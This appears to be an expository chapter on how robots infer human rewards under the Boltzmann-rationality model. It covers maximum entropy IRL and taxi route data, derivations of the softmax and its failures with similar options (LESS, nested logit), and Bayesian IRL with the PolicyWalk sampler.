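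### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

The 2008 paper derives the exponential probabilities of trajectories instead of assuming them. It describes each route by features, such as the number of left turns or miles of motorway, and requires the model's average for each feature to equal the average in the recorded routes. Many probability distributions meet this requirement, so the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which favours some routes over others only as much as matching the averages requires.

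The solution gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. The weights define the reward function, and their scale includes β. To fit them, the program raises a feature's weight if the recorded routes contain more of that feature than the model predicts, lowers it if they contain less, and repeats until the recorded and predicted amounts match.

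Ziebart and colleagues tested this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They treated the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states. Twenty-two features described road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They discarded trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, trained the models on a fifth of the rest, and held back 7,403 trips for testing. They gave each model a trip's start and end points and had it predict the route.

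| Model | Average share of route matched | Trips matched at least 90% | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Q* model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Q* model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Trajectory model | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning is an earlier method that looks for costs under which the recorded route has a lower total cost than the alternatives by a clear margin. It cannot assign a probability to a route. The "cheapest route" row uses the costs learned with the Q* model but predicts the route with the lowest total cost.

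The trajectory model did best on every measure, and the paper reports its improvements as significant at the 1% level. In route matching, it beats predicting the fastest route by 6.4 percentage points, but it beats the Q* model by only 1.5, or 1.05 if the Q* model predicts the highest-reward route. Most of the 6.4-point gain comes from learning drivers' preferences, which the Q* model does nearly as well.

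The gap in log probability looks more impressive. If the logarithms are natural, the trajectory model makes a typical recorded trip about 2.9 times as probable. However, the researchers trained it on a restricted set of reasonably good routes to save time and limit loops. If they also calculated the log probabilities over that set, the trajectory model would have an advantage, because its total probability would be divided among fewer routes.

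### When outcomes are random

The trajectory model and the soft-Q model make different predictions when actions have uncertain results. The taxi study could not distinguish between them, because a driver who turns into a street reliably ends up on that street.

In a variant of the earlier choice between the ledge and the detour, still with β = 0.2, the outcome on the ledge is random. The walker finds something worth 50 to her with probability 0.01, and otherwise she slips, which is worth −5. The expected value is −4.45 for the ledge and 4 for the detour. She has no further choices to make, so the soft-Q model uses the ledge's expected value and predicts that she takes the ledge 16% of the time.

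The simplest way to extend the trajectory model is to multiply each trajectory's exponential weight by the probability of the chance events in it. The ledge then has a weight of 0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99 × e⁻¹ = 220.6, compared with 2.2 for the detour. The model predicts that she takes the ledge 99% of the time, and it implies that 99.8% of people who take the ledge will find the prize, although the true chance is 1%.

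*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) calls such values optimistic, because one very good outcome can dominate them even when terrible outcomes are likely. The model in effect assumes that the person has some control over chance. Gleave and Toyer make the same point with a choice between a long, safe path and a risky shortcut, simplified from an example in Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). They show that any trajectory, however improbable, can receive arbitrarily large weight if its return is high enough.

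The mathematical difference is where the averaging over chance takes place. The optimistic version averages the exponentials and then takes the logarithm:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + (1/β) log Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) exp(βV(s′))

The soft Bellman equation averages the values themselves. With only one possible next state, the logarithm undoes the exponential and the two formulas agree.

The 2008 paper presented the multiplied version as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour. Its more exact formula first draws the result of every possible action at random, then applies the trajectory model to the resulting predictable world. That formula has a different fault, because the walker chooses as if she already knew whether she would slip. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues objected that states a person has not yet seen cannot influence her actions. They replaced ordinary entropy with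 causal entropy, which measures the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions up to that moment.

Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trajectory is the causal entropy of the person's actions plus the entropy of the environment's own randomness. A method that maximises the total is biased towards actions with uncertain results. Maximising only the causal part removes what *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the "bonus entropy" of the environment, and leads to the soft Bellman equation. The model still rewards a spread of choices, but no longer rewards actions for having uncertain results. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) likewise restricts the plain exponential form for trajectories to deterministic environments.

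Ziebart and colleagues tested the new method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. They generated five hovering flights by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions, then learned a cost function from the flights. Judged by the true costs, a controller that was optimal for the learned costs did better than the original flights, while one trained by maximum margin planning did poorly. The method can therefore recover useful costs from noisy demonstrations, but the errors were randomly generated, so the result is not evidence about how people make mistakes.

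The soft-Q model and the trajectory model agree except where chance matters, and there the soft-Q model looks safer for predicting people. The choice between soft Q-values and Q* is less clear. The taxi results slightly favour soft values for routes, but the ledge example suggests a case where they would mislead.

### People who are still learning the values

All four models assume that the person already knows what her options are worth. A newcomer to a building doesn't, and neither does someone trying out films to see which kinds she likes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a program designed to infer such a learner's preferences from her states and actions, without access to the reward she experiences after each action.

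In their Boltzmann version, the learner applies the softmax to Q̂, her current estimate of Q*, so her probability of choosing action a in state s at time t is proportional to exp(βQ̂_t(s,a)). They also assume that the estimate improves. For each state, the sum over visits of the largest error in her Q-values must grow more slowly than the number of visits, so her average error shrinks towards zero. They need this separate assumption because Boltzmann rationality doesn't describe how people learn; with a fixed β, it only makes their choices noisy.

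The program counts how often the person has taken each action in a state, takes the logarithms of these frequencies and divides them by β. The differences between the results are its estimates of the gaps between Q-values.

At the junction from the earlier examples, the true Q-values of left and straight differ by 1, as do those of straight and right. Suppose that β = 1 and that a visitor chooses at random on her first 20 visits, because she doesn't yet know the building, and then acts on the correct values. After 100 visits, the gaps inferred from the expected frequencies are 0.82 and 0.64, so her early random choices make her look more indifferent than she is. After 1,000 visits, the gaps are 0.98 and 0.95, because the first 20 visits are only 2% of the total.

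The paper proves in general that if her total error grows like the square root of the number of steps, the program's total error grows at about the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, so its average error also goes to zero. The guarantee for an environment with several states gives less weight to states she seldom visits. It also applies in each state only after she has tried every action there, which could take a very long time if there are many actions.

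The guarantee is weaker for people who rarely err. The part of the bound that comes from limited data is proportional to 1/(βκ), where κ is the probability of the rarest action. At the junction, this factor is about 11 when β = 1 and about 140 when β = 3. A careful walker almost never turns right, so the program has little evidence of how bad a right turn is.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner, assuming only that she has "no regret", meaning that her average loss per step, compared with the best policy in hindsight, goes to zero. The program can then predict her best action well by assuming that it is whatever she did last time in that state. But no method is guaranteed to learn the rest of her preferences, because a no-regret learner need not make the mistakes that would reveal the value of her other options. If she always takes the same action, the program cannot tell whether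 the alternatives are just as good or completely worthless.

These results are theorems about idealised learners, and the program must be given the value of β. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that some method can also predict a Boltzmann learner's choice probabilities with an error that doesn't depend on how rare the rarest action is. The assumption that the person's estimates improve can also fail. A visitor who never discovers the unmarked side passage to door A will keep undervaluing the left turn, and the program will keep inferring that it is worth less to her than it really is.

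## Why an exponential, and when does that form fail?

Every version of the model turns its Q-values into probabilities with an exponential. Other functions would also make better actions more likely, so the exponential needs a separate justification. Researchers have found several, which start from quite different premises.

### Luce's rule about odds

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. Under IIA, a walker who turns left at the junction e times as often as she goes straight keeps those odds if someone blocks the dead end on the right.

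A person who makes uniform slips breaks this rule. With ε = 0.5, she turns left four times as often as she goes straight. If a fourth corridor opens that is better than the other three, she goes left or straight only by accident, and therefore equally often.

IIA alone doesn't produce an exponential. It implies that each option has a positive weight and is chosen with probability equal to its share of the total weight. The walker who chooses with probability proportional to Q + 1 also satisfies IIA. Lecture notes from the University of Chicago (2023) derive the exponential by defining an option's value as the logarithm of its weight and assuming that the choice of benchmark option makes no difference. With that definition, almost any weights fit the formula. A robot can't use that definition because it computes Q-values by adding up rewards, and these may not equal the logarithms of the person's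 choice weights.

The robot therefore needs a further premise, that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values. Write ψ(d) for the odds when the difference is d. At the junction, the odds of left against straight, times the odds of straight against right, must equal the odds of left against right. In general,

ψ(x)ψ(y) = ψ(x + y)

It follows that ψ(2) = ψ(1)², that ψ(½) is the square root of ψ(1), and so on for every fraction. If ψ always increases, it has no room to do anything else between the fractions, so ψ(d) = ψ(1)^d. Writing ψ(1) as e^β gives the Boltzmann formula. (The argument leaves the size of β open.)

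This proof needs at least three options. With only two, there is no middle option to link the odds, so they can be any increasing function of the difference in value, as long as swapping the options inverts them. Suppose a walker has normally distributed noise in her values, as in the probit model, and her odds are e to 1 when two options differ by 1. When they differ by 2, her odds are about 8.2 to 1, compared with e² ≈ 7.4 to 1 for a Boltzmann-rational walker. Both walkers satisfy IIA if they only choose between pairs. At the junction, the probit walker can't keep all three sets of pairwise odds, because 2.72 × 2.72 is about 7.4, not 8.2.

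The two models are also hard to tell apart when people choose between only two options. *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) reports that a table in Luce's own book showed virtually identical predictions for such choices. Pitis notes that this matters for training language models on human feedback, where raters typically say which of two answers they prefer. The exponential may still be a natural choice there, but IIA doesn't require it.

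### Noise in the values

Another derivation of the exponential starts from a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. He supposed that a person gets a randomly noisy impression of each option's value and picks the option that seems best at that moment. Economists call such models random utility models. Thurstone tentatively chose normal noise. Holman and Marley later showed that the softmax formula results if the noise is independent across options and follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The probability that Gumbel noise is below x is exp(−e^(−βx)).

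This can be shown by converting each noisy value into a waiting time, T = exp(−β(Q + noise)), so that the highest value has the shortest wait. The probability that T is longer than t is exp(−t·e^(βQ)), so T behaves like the wait for an alarm that goes off at random at a constant rate of e^(βQ). When several such alarms are running, the probability that a particular one goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

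Yellott proved that when each option has independent noise from the same distribution, and people choose from sets of three as well as from pairs, only Gumbel noise produces the exponential form. For pairs alone, other distributions give the same choice probabilities. He also conjectured that experiments with three options could distinguish any two noise distributions. He later found a counterexample, but it doesn't affect the Gumbel result.

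The noise must also be the same size for every option. Pitis gives an example in which option a seems worth 2 or 5 with equal probability, b seems worth 0 or 4, and c is always worth 3. Without c, a beats b in three of four cases, so the odds are 3 to 1. With c available, a wins in two cases, b in one and c in one, so the odds between a and b fall to 2 to 1. Someone who knows some corridors better than others might well choose this way.

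If one tray holds a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and a larger tray holds k identical copies of each, it seems reasonable that a person should be equally likely to choose coffee from either tray. This condition is weaker than IIA, but Yellott shows that among random utility models with independent, identically distributed noise, only those with Gumbel noise satisfy it for every k. With Gumbel noise, the highest noisy value among k copies of a drink has the same distribution as that of a single cup whose value is (log k)/β higher. Every drink gains the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change. With normal noise, the highest noisy value varies less as k grows, so the person would choose her favourite drink more often from the larger tray.

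### Noise as hidden reasons

Economists usually interpret the noise differently from Thurstone. In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, McFadden assumes that a household picks the best home for itself without error. The noise represents factors that matter to the household but are missing from the researcher's data.

In 1987, John Rust extended this idea to sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) set out the assumptions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. At every step, each action carries an extra reward that the person sees but the observer doesn't. These extra rewards are added to the ordinary ones and drawn independently, across actions and steps, from Gumbel distributions with the same scale. They affect later states only through the person's choice. Under these assumptions, a perfect optimiser looks to the observer like someone who samples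 actions from a softmax over soft Q-values.

The entropy bonus is then the average hidden reward of the action she takes. For an action with probability p, that average is −(1/β) log p. On the ledge from the previous section, where β was 0.2, a walker who takes the misstep gets an average hidden reward of 10.6 from it. This more than makes up for the 10 she loses compared with the good step, so on this account the misstep wasn't a mistake. That is plausible for someone who crosses the street because she has spotted a friend, but it makes little sense for someone who loses her footing.

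Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption and the assumption of fresh draws restrictive, but explain that both make the calculations much easier. Fresh draws seem especially unrealistic for pedestrians, because someone with an unobserved reason to prefer a particular corridor today will often have the same reason tomorrow.

### A price on deliberation

People may also choose imperfectly because choosing well takes effort. Suppose a person has a default, meaning probabilities p₀(a) with which she would act if she gave the matter no thought, and that departing from it costs her something. She picks the probabilities p(a) that maximise

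Σ_a p(a)Q(a) − (1/β) Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/p₀(a))

The second sum is the relative entropy between p and p₀. It is zero if she sticks to her default and grows as she moves away from it. At the maximum, she can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another, so Q(a) − (1/β) log(p(a)/p₀(a)) must be the same for all actions. Rearranging gives

p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(βQ(a))

If the default gives all actions equal probability, p₀ cancels and the softmax formula remains. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes this kind of derivation to Ortega and Braun (2013). It interprets the person as initially indifferent, and β as reflecting how much energy she can spend finding out which actions are good.

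Matějka and McKay (2015) derive the same form by modeling a person who first decides how much to learn about her options, subject to a penalty based on entropy, and then chooses using what she has learned. Rawat and Rust point out that this model describes a single decision. For a sequence of decisions, it would also have to track her beliefs, which change as she learns by doing.

The default can make a worse action more likely than a better one, which the plain Boltzmann model never allows. Suppose that, without thinking, a walker would go straight on with probability 0.6 and take each of the other turns with probability 0.2. At β = 1, she goes straight with probability 0.49 and left with probability 0.45, although left is better.

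This account doesn't answer the objection that some values are harder to work out than others. The penalty depends on how far her choice probabilities move from the default, so finding an easily overlooked side passage carries no larger penalty than finding a signposted corridor.

### Axioms for agents

The information-cost and Luce arguments concern one choice at a time, and say nothing about how later choices affect the value of an action now. Pitis derives both the softmax policy and the soft Bellman equation from axioms. He separates chance, which the environment imposes, from choice, which the agent makes itself. For chance, he keeps the usual axioms of expected utility, under which a gamble between fixed plans is worth the average of its outcomes. For choice, he adds three conditions:

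- Policy IIA: the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values.
- Value IIA: an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action became unavailable.
- Monotonicity: better actions are more likely, and improving an option never makes the choice as a whole less valuable.

Policy IIA and monotonicity give the softmax by Luce's argument. Value IIA then ties the policy to the value of having the choice, so that an action's probability is 1 − exp(−β × loss), where the loss is the drop in soft value when that action is removed. At the junction with β = 1, the soft value is log 11.11 = 2.41. Closing the left-hand corridor reduces it by 1.094, so the probability of turning left is 1 − e^(−1.094) = 0.665. Closing the dead end reduces it by 0.094, so the probability of entering the dead end is 0.090.

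The proof builds up a set of options one action at a time, and the total value can't depend on whether action 2 or action 3 is added first. Pitis shows that, once the policy is a softmax, this and the other conditions hold only if removing an action of probability p lowers the total value by −(1/β) log(1 − p). Adding up these amounts gives the log-sum-exp in the soft Bellman equation.

The argument depends heavily on Value IIA, as Pitis acknowledges. Without it, the agent would still choose by the softmax, but the axioms wouldn't determine which Q-values it should use. The Q* and noisy-future models both violate it. If three corridors are equally good, closing one loses no value in either model, and the same is true if there are only two. But each corridor has probability 1/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so the same loss, zero, corresponds to different probabilities.

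Pitis offers two substitutes for Value IIA. One requires that a small rise in an action's Q-value increase the value of the choice in proportion to the action's probability. The other assumes that the value of a choice is the best available trade-off between expected Q-value and a separate cost for each probability. Given his remaining assumptions, both are equivalent to Value IIA, so neither helps anyone who doubts it. He also says that the axioms assume the value of having a choice and don't explain it.

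Value IIA brings in the entropy bonus that made the ledge more valuable because a misstep was possible there, so it is doubtful as a description of people. But Pitis's axioms are prescriptions for artificial agents, whereas Luce, Thurstone, McFadden and Rust were trying to describe human choice. The information-cost argument derives the best policy for someone with limited resources, so it describes people only if they use those resources well.

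Pitis sees the agreement between so many derivations as evidence that the Boltzmann form is structurally important. The agreement is weaker evidence that the form predicts people well, because the derivations overlap. By Yellott's theorem, independent Gumbel noise and Luce's axiom are equivalent assumptions about choices, and both imply independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The information-cost argument also implies IIA if the default gives all actions equal weight, however many there are. If people violate IIA, all three derivations fail to describe their choices.

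### Buses and paraphrases

Gérard Debreu described a case in 1960 where IIA looks wrong, and it later became famous as the problem of the red bus and the blue bus. A commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, so she does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route and timetable. IIA requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay even, so the softmax gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3. But a commuter who doesn't care about colours will presumably go on driving half the time and divide her bus trips between the two buses. (*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites Debreu for the remark that the Boltzmann model violates IIA. In Luce's sense the model satisfies IIA exactly, and it is the commuter who violates it.)

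Pitis gives a more extreme example, in which a language model chooses among eleven answers of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The softmax gives each answer a probability of 1/11, so the paraphrases together get about 91% and the distinct answer about 9%. If the ten paraphrases counted as a single answer, the distinct one would get half.

In random utility terms, the softmax fails here because it assumes that the noise in each option's value is independent. A commuter who feels like taking the bus today feels like taking either bus, so the noise in the two buses' values is nearly the same. McFadden makes this point about homes in the same neighbourhood, which share any neighbourhood features the researcher hasn't recorded. Yellott's larger tray avoids the problem only because it has equally many copies of every drink. With ten cups of coffee, one of tea and one of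 milk, all equally good, the softmax gives coffee a probability of 5/6, up from 1/3 with one cup of each.

The same problem can arise from how a robot's designer divides behavior into separate actions. Suppose the map of the junction divides the corridor straight ahead into two lanes, each with a Q-value of 1. At β = 1, the probability of going straight rises from 0.245 to 0.393 and the probability of turning left falls from 0.665 to 0.534, even though the building and the walker haven't changed. Pitis notes that for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the designer must choose a reference measure, which determines how much each range of actions counts before the exponential is applied.

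IIA can also hold for single actions and fail for whole routes. In the earlier example with three equally good routes, the Q* model satisfies IIA at each fork, but the odds of route 3 against route 1 are 2 to 1 when route 2 exists and 1 to 1 when it doesn't. The trajectory model satisfies IIA between routes.

### A correction for similar trajectories

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that unequal numbers of similar options are normal in robotics. A robot arm can follow a continuum of paths, and a path through open space has many more near-copies than one that squeezes between two obstacles. Their model, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), divides each trajectory's exponential weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

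P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ s(ξ,ξ′)

Here ξ is a trajectory, R(ξ) is its total reward, and s(ξ,ξ′) is its similarity to another trajectory ξ′. Similarity is highest when the two have the same features, such as length or distance from an obstacle, and falls off along a bell curve as the features diverge. The width of the curve determines how different two trajectories can be and still count as similar. The program chooses the width that best fits the spread of a sample of trajectories.

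Suppose a person can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the two paths are equally good. If two near-copies of the right-hand path are added, the Boltzmann probability of going left drops from 0.5 to 0.25. If LESS treats the three right-hand paths as identical to each other and completely unlike the left-hand one, it divides the weight of each right-hand path by 3, and the probability of going left stays at 0.5.

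Bobu and colleagues tested this prediction online. They recruited 80 people, excluded 3 who failed an attention check, and showed the rest a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group chose between a left-hand path and a right-hand path of equal length, plus a bad path included to catch inattentive participants, and 47.5% went left. The other group, of 37 people, had two additional right-hand paths to choose from. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4).

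The result supports the idea that people group similar paths, but it is less decisive than the p-values suggest. The test treats 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people and has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If the true figure were 55%, the Boltzmann prediction would be 29%, and the observed 41% of 37 people would no longer differ significantly from it. The researchers also set the crowding by hand, at 3 for the right-hand paths and 1 for the left-hand one, so the experiment didn't test the bell curve or the automatic choice of width. Participants also picked a path drawn on a screen, which is closer to choosing among discrete options than to moving an arm through space.

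"LESS is More" next simulated demonstrations to see how the choice of model affects what a robot infers. Across eight reward functions, with 150 random draws for each, whichever of LESS and the Boltzmann model had generated the demonstrations also recovered the true reward better. This shows that using the correct model of the demonstrator improves inference, but it doesn't show that LESS is the correct model of people.

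The simulations also show that a robot using the Boltzmann model can learn too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives and too much from one with few. The similar alternatives all appear in the denominator, so having many of them makes the demonstration look improbable even under the correct reward.

In the last experiment, 12 people guided a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a coffee mug. They had to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, or away from their own body. No program can add up the weights of all the paths the arm could take, so the robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of paths. The researchers drew ten samples of each size, from 10 to 1,000 paths, and measured how much the robot's inferences varied between samples of the same size.

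On the laptop task, LESS gave significantly more consistent conclusions than the Boltzmann model with 10, 30 and 100 paths (p < 0.001), but the two did not differ significantly with 300 or 1,000. LESS was also more consistent overall on the table task. On the task of avoiding the person's body, the methods differed significantly only with 1,000 paths. When the robot pooled the demonstrations of all 12 people, LESS was less consistent than the Boltzmann model. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a few demonstrations with rare features dominate the Boltzmann calculation, which makes its conclusions stable whether or not those demonstrations point to the right reward.

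Since the participants' true rewards were unknown, the experiment measured only how consistent the robot's inferences were. A robot that always inferred the same wrong reward would get a perfect score. LESS seems useful for learning from one demonstration with a small sample of paths, but its advantage with more data is unproven.

### The nested logit

Economists had a remedy for similar options long before LESS. The nested logit sorts the options into groups and applies the softmax twice, first between groups and then within the chosen group:

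P(group k) ∝ exp(μI_k), where I_k = (1/β_k) log Σ_{a in k} exp(β_k Q(a))

P(a | group k) ∝ exp(β_k Q(a))

I_k, which McFadden calls the inclusive value, is the soft value of choosing within group k. The coefficient β_k sets how strongly the person favors higher-value options within the group, and μ sets how strongly she favors higher-value groups. If μ = β_k for every group, the formula reduces to the ordinary softmax. As μ/β_k gets smaller, an option that improves draws more of its added probability from the rest of its group and less from options outside it.

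For the eleven answers, the ten paraphrases together have 10^(μ/β_k) times the weight of the distinct answer. The distinct answer's probability is 9% when μ/β_k is 1, 24% when it is 0.5, and 44% when it is 0.1. As μ/β_k approaches 0, the paraphrases come to count as one answer and the distinct answer's probability approaches 50%.

McFadden shows that the nested logit is still a random utility model as long as the ratio μ/β_k is between 0 and 1. Each option's noise is still Gumbel-distributed, but it is correlated with the noise of other options in the same group. The quantity 1 − μ/β_k measures how similar the hidden features of a group's members are. Researchers can estimate it from people's choices and test whether it is zero, in which case the plain model without groups was adequate.

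A nested logit would match the 41% in the online path experiment if the similarity of the right-hand paths were about 0.75. This shows that people needn't treat similar paths as either fully separate or fully identical. It isn't evidence for the nested logit, though, because the model uses one adjustable number to match one observation.

### What the repairs require

The plain model needs only Q-values and β. For the nested logit, the modeller must also decide which options belong together and estimate a similarity for each group. This is easy for buses but harder for two paths around a fountain, which a commuter might see as one route and someone who wants to sit in the sun might see as two.

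LESS replaces the groups with a continuous measure of similarity, but a designer has to choose the features that define it. Bobu and colleagues ran a simulation in which similarity depended on two features missing from the robot's model, and LESS still recovered the reward better than the Boltzmann model. They advise caution about this result, because if a missing feature made every option look different to people, people would behave much as the Boltzmann model predicts, and LESS could do worse.

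Setting the default probabilities p₀ in the information-cost formula is another way to fix this. If p₀ gives the distinct answer 1/2 and each paraphrase 1/20, the distinct answer also gets half of the final probability. But the designer then has to supply a default probability for every action, and giving the two kinds of answer equal shares requires the same judgement about similarity as before.

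Giving up IIA also has a practical drawback. McFadden shows that, if the plain model is correct, researchers can estimate people's preferences by comparing each chosen option with a small random sample of the others, and the estimates will approach the true values as the number of observed choices grows. This helps greatly when people are choosing among a city's hundreds of thousands of homes, but it depends on IIA. Pitis points out that IIA also lets engineers add or remove actions without recalibrating the odds between the rest.

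To find out whether a repair is worthwhile, Pitis suggests picking two actions and checking whether the odds of choosing one over the other change when other actions are added or removed. If the odds stay the same, IIA holds for that pair. The robot can run this test on people only where their options change, as in a building where staff sometimes close a corridor, and it has to see enough choices both before and after the change.

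## How does the model turn observed actions into a reward function?

The robot uses the model to compute how probable the person's recorded actions would be under each candidate reward function, then applies Bayes' rule to infer how probable each candidate is given those actions. IRL extends this method from the short list of goals used in the earlier predictions to reward functions in general, which may assign a separate number to every state.

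Let D be a record of state-action pairs and R a candidate reward function. The likelihood of the record is

P(D|R) = Π_{(s,a) in D} [exp(βQ*(s,a;R)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b;R))]

where Q*(s,a;R) is the Q-value that follows from R. With a prior P(R), the posterior is

P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R) P(R)

The chance events in the record also have probabilities, but these are the same for every candidate reward, so they cancel.

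Suppose the robot must infer how much the person dislikes walking from her choices at the original junction, with one door and a dead end on the right. It assigns equal prior probability to penalties of 0, 1 and 3 per length of corridor and assumes β = 1. She passes the junction ten times, turning left nine times and going straight on once.

| Cost per length | Likelihood of the record | Posterior probability |
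|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000017 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.0062 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.0299 | 0.827 |

If the robot assumed that people choose perfectly, the one time the person walked straight on would rule out every positive cost. Under the Boltzmann model, it only lowers the odds that the cost is 3 rather than 1 from about 25 to 1 to about 5 to 1. A cost of 1 with β = 3 would fit the observed walks exactly as well as a cost of 3 with β = 1, so the robot needs some other source for β. The door's value doesn't affect the result, because every route ends there.

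### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach under the name Bayesian IRL. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise her total reward, so she isn't, for instance, taking random actions to explore. They also assume that her policy is stationary, meaning that it doesn't change over time or depend on what she did before. Stationarity lets them multiply the probabilities of separate actions, but it doesn't hold for a newcomer who is still learning her way around.

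The prior can encode knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplace distribution centred on zero if most states have negligible rewards, and a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends if a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones.

The paper's likelihood formula has a flaw, at least as printed. The probability of one action is exp(βQ*) divided by a normaliser, and the paper merges the normalisers of all the actions into a single constant Z. But each normaliser is the softmax denominator, which contains Q-values and so changes with the reward function. The paper's proof that its sampler converges quickly leaves out Z and uses only the sum of the Q-values of the recorded actions.

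The denominators matter a great deal in the corridor example. If the door is worth 4, all three Q-values are 4 when walking costs nothing, and they are 2, 1 and 0 when it costs 1 per length. The Q-values of the recorded actions add up to 40 in the first case and 19 in the second. Without the denominators, the record would favour free walking by a factor of e²¹, or about 1.3 billion, whereas with them it favours a cost of 1 by about 370 to 1. Leaving them out favours any hypothesis that gives every action a high Q-value, whether or not it predicts what the person did. Later work keeps the denominators, including *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) and a 2024 paper by Bajgar and colleagues.

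### The PolicyWalk sampler

Each state has its own unknown reward, so there are far too many possible reward functions to list in a table. Ramachandran and Amir instead draw samples from the posterior with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one reward function to another and spends more time at the probable ones.

1. Pick a random reward vector R, with one number per state, from a grid of evenly spaced values.
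2. Find the optimal policy for R by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions until no switch helps.
3. Propose a neighbouring reward vector R̃ on the grid.
4. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under R̃. If some action now beats the one that the policy prescribes, run policy iteration again, starting from the current policy.
5. Move to R̃ with probability min(1, P(R̃|D)/P(R|D)), and otherwise stay at R.
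6. Go back to step 3.

In the corridor example, a sampler at a cost of 3 would accept a proposed move to a cost of 1 with probability 0.21, and it would always accept the reverse move. In the long run, it would therefore spend 4.8 times as long at a cost of 3 as at a cost of 1, which matches the posterior. The sampler never needs the overall probability of the record, P(D), because it is the same for every reward and cancels in the ratio used in step 5.

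Step 4 saves work because a small change in the rewards usually leaves the best policy unchanged or nearly unchanged. For a fixed policy, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so updating them takes little computation.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows only with the square of the number of states, N. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They say this is not a real restriction, because scaling the rewards back up afterwards doesn't change the best policy. But if β stays the same, rewards that small describe an expert who chooses almost at random, so the guarantee covers an easier problem than most real ones. For example, with 100 states, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −0.01 and 0.01, no two Q-values differ by more than 0.2, so at β = 1 the best action is at most 1.22 times as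 likely as the worst.

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on randomly generated MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of simulated imperfect expert and no human data. One expert learned by trial and error and stopped before reaching the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. For both, Bayesian IRL recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm did, and the resulting policies lost less reward. Neither expert chose actions by the softmax formula, so the method tolerated at least these two departures from its assumptions.

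Another test used simulated adventure games, in which an agent collects treasure in a dungeon and avoids guards and traps. Similar states in these games tend to have similar rewards, and an informative prior that linked the rewards of neighbouring states did significantly better than priors that treated every state separately.

### Acting on an uncertain reward

Inference leaves a robot with many possible reward functions, but the robot needs a single policy to act. Ramachandran and Amir show that it should average the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and follow the optimal policy for the average.

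The reason is that the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights depend only on how often and how soon the policy visits each state. The average value of a policy over all the candidate rewards therefore equals its value under the average reward. The policy loss is the value of the best policy for the true reward minus the value of the policy that the robot follows. The robot can't influence the first term, so it minimises its expected loss by maximising the second. (The theorem claims this for every p-norm of the losses in different states, but the argument works only when the losses are added up.)

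Averaging over the posterior ignores risk. If a patch of floor is worth 1 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05, its average reward is 0.45, so the robot will take a detour to cross it. Brown and Niekum use the posterior to measure this risk. For each sampled reward function, they compute how much less reward the robot's policy would earn than the best policy for that function. They then take a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th, and add a margin for the limited number of samples. A hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed could ask for more demonstrations if this figure was too high.

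### Why mistakes are informative

In the softmax formula, the logarithm of the odds between two actions is proportional to the gap between their Q-values:

log(P(a|s)/P(b|s)) = β(Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))

If an observer knows that β = 1 and sees the walker go left, straight and right with frequencies of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, they can calculate that log(0.665/0.245) and log(0.245/0.090) are both 1. Left is therefore better than straight by 1, and straight is better than right by 1.

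A perfect optimiser would turn left every time, and the observer would learn only that left is at least as good as the alternatives.

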